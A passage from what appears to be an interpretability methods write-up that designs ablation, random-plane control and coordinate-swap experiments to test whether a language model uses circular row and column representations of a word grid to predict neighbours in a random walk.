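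| Plane removed | Probability on valid neighbours | Probability two rows away | Probability two columns away |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Column plane | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| Row plane | 30% | 40% | 0% |
| Both | 16% | 40% | 40% |

These figures describe a perfect predictor that relies entirely on the two circles. A real model will make some errors before any removal and may have other sources of information, so the changes should be smaller. The test therefore depends on which kind of error increases more. Removing the column plane should increase column errors more than row errors, and removing the row plane should do the opposite. General damage to the network would increase both kinds equally. If neither increases, and the modes do not return in later layers, the model doesn't need the circles for this task.

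Another control moves each word the same distance as removal would, but in a plane that follows neither circle. To find such a plane, the experimenter draws random patterns over the 25 words, makes them perpendicular to the four slow modes, and converts them into directions with the same formula. These directions should also be perpendicular to the row and column planes in activation space. Matching the distance is necessary because the directions usually have less variance than the circles, so removing them would be too weak a test. Repeating this with many random patterns gives a range of effects to compare with the effect of the real removal.

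Swaps can test each circle separately, which Park and colleagues did not do. Replacing the last word's column coordinates with those of the word two columns to its right, while keeping its row coordinates, should make the model predict the neighbours of that second word. One of those four neighbours also borders the original word, so a model unaffected by the swap would score 25% if it spread its predictions evenly over the original word's neighbours. Swapping the coordinates on both circles for those of a word two rows and two columns away lowers this baseline to zero.

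The experimenter should also apply part of each swap, for example a quarter, half and three quarters of the full distance. A straight line between two neighbouring words on a circle passes slightly inside it, so the experimenter should move the word along the arc. If the predictions shift steadily from the old neighbours to the new ones, later layers are using the position. An abrupt change at one distance could still reflect a normal decision threshold, but it could also mean the network has stopped processing the vector normally.

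As in the line-break experiment, the same removals should not affect unrelated predictions. To check this, the experimenter can insert ordinary sentences between stretches of the walk and measure the error on those sentences. An increase in that error would suggest that the plane also carries other features.

To distinguish use of the map from copying, the experimenter can omit one of the grid's 50 links from the walk in both directions, which changes the slow modes only slightly. The experimenter then swaps the last word onto a target word at one end of the missing link. The word at the other end never followed the target in the walk, so a copying circuit has no basis for predicting it. A model that computes neighbours from the two circles should give that word nearly as much probability as each of the target's other three neighbours.
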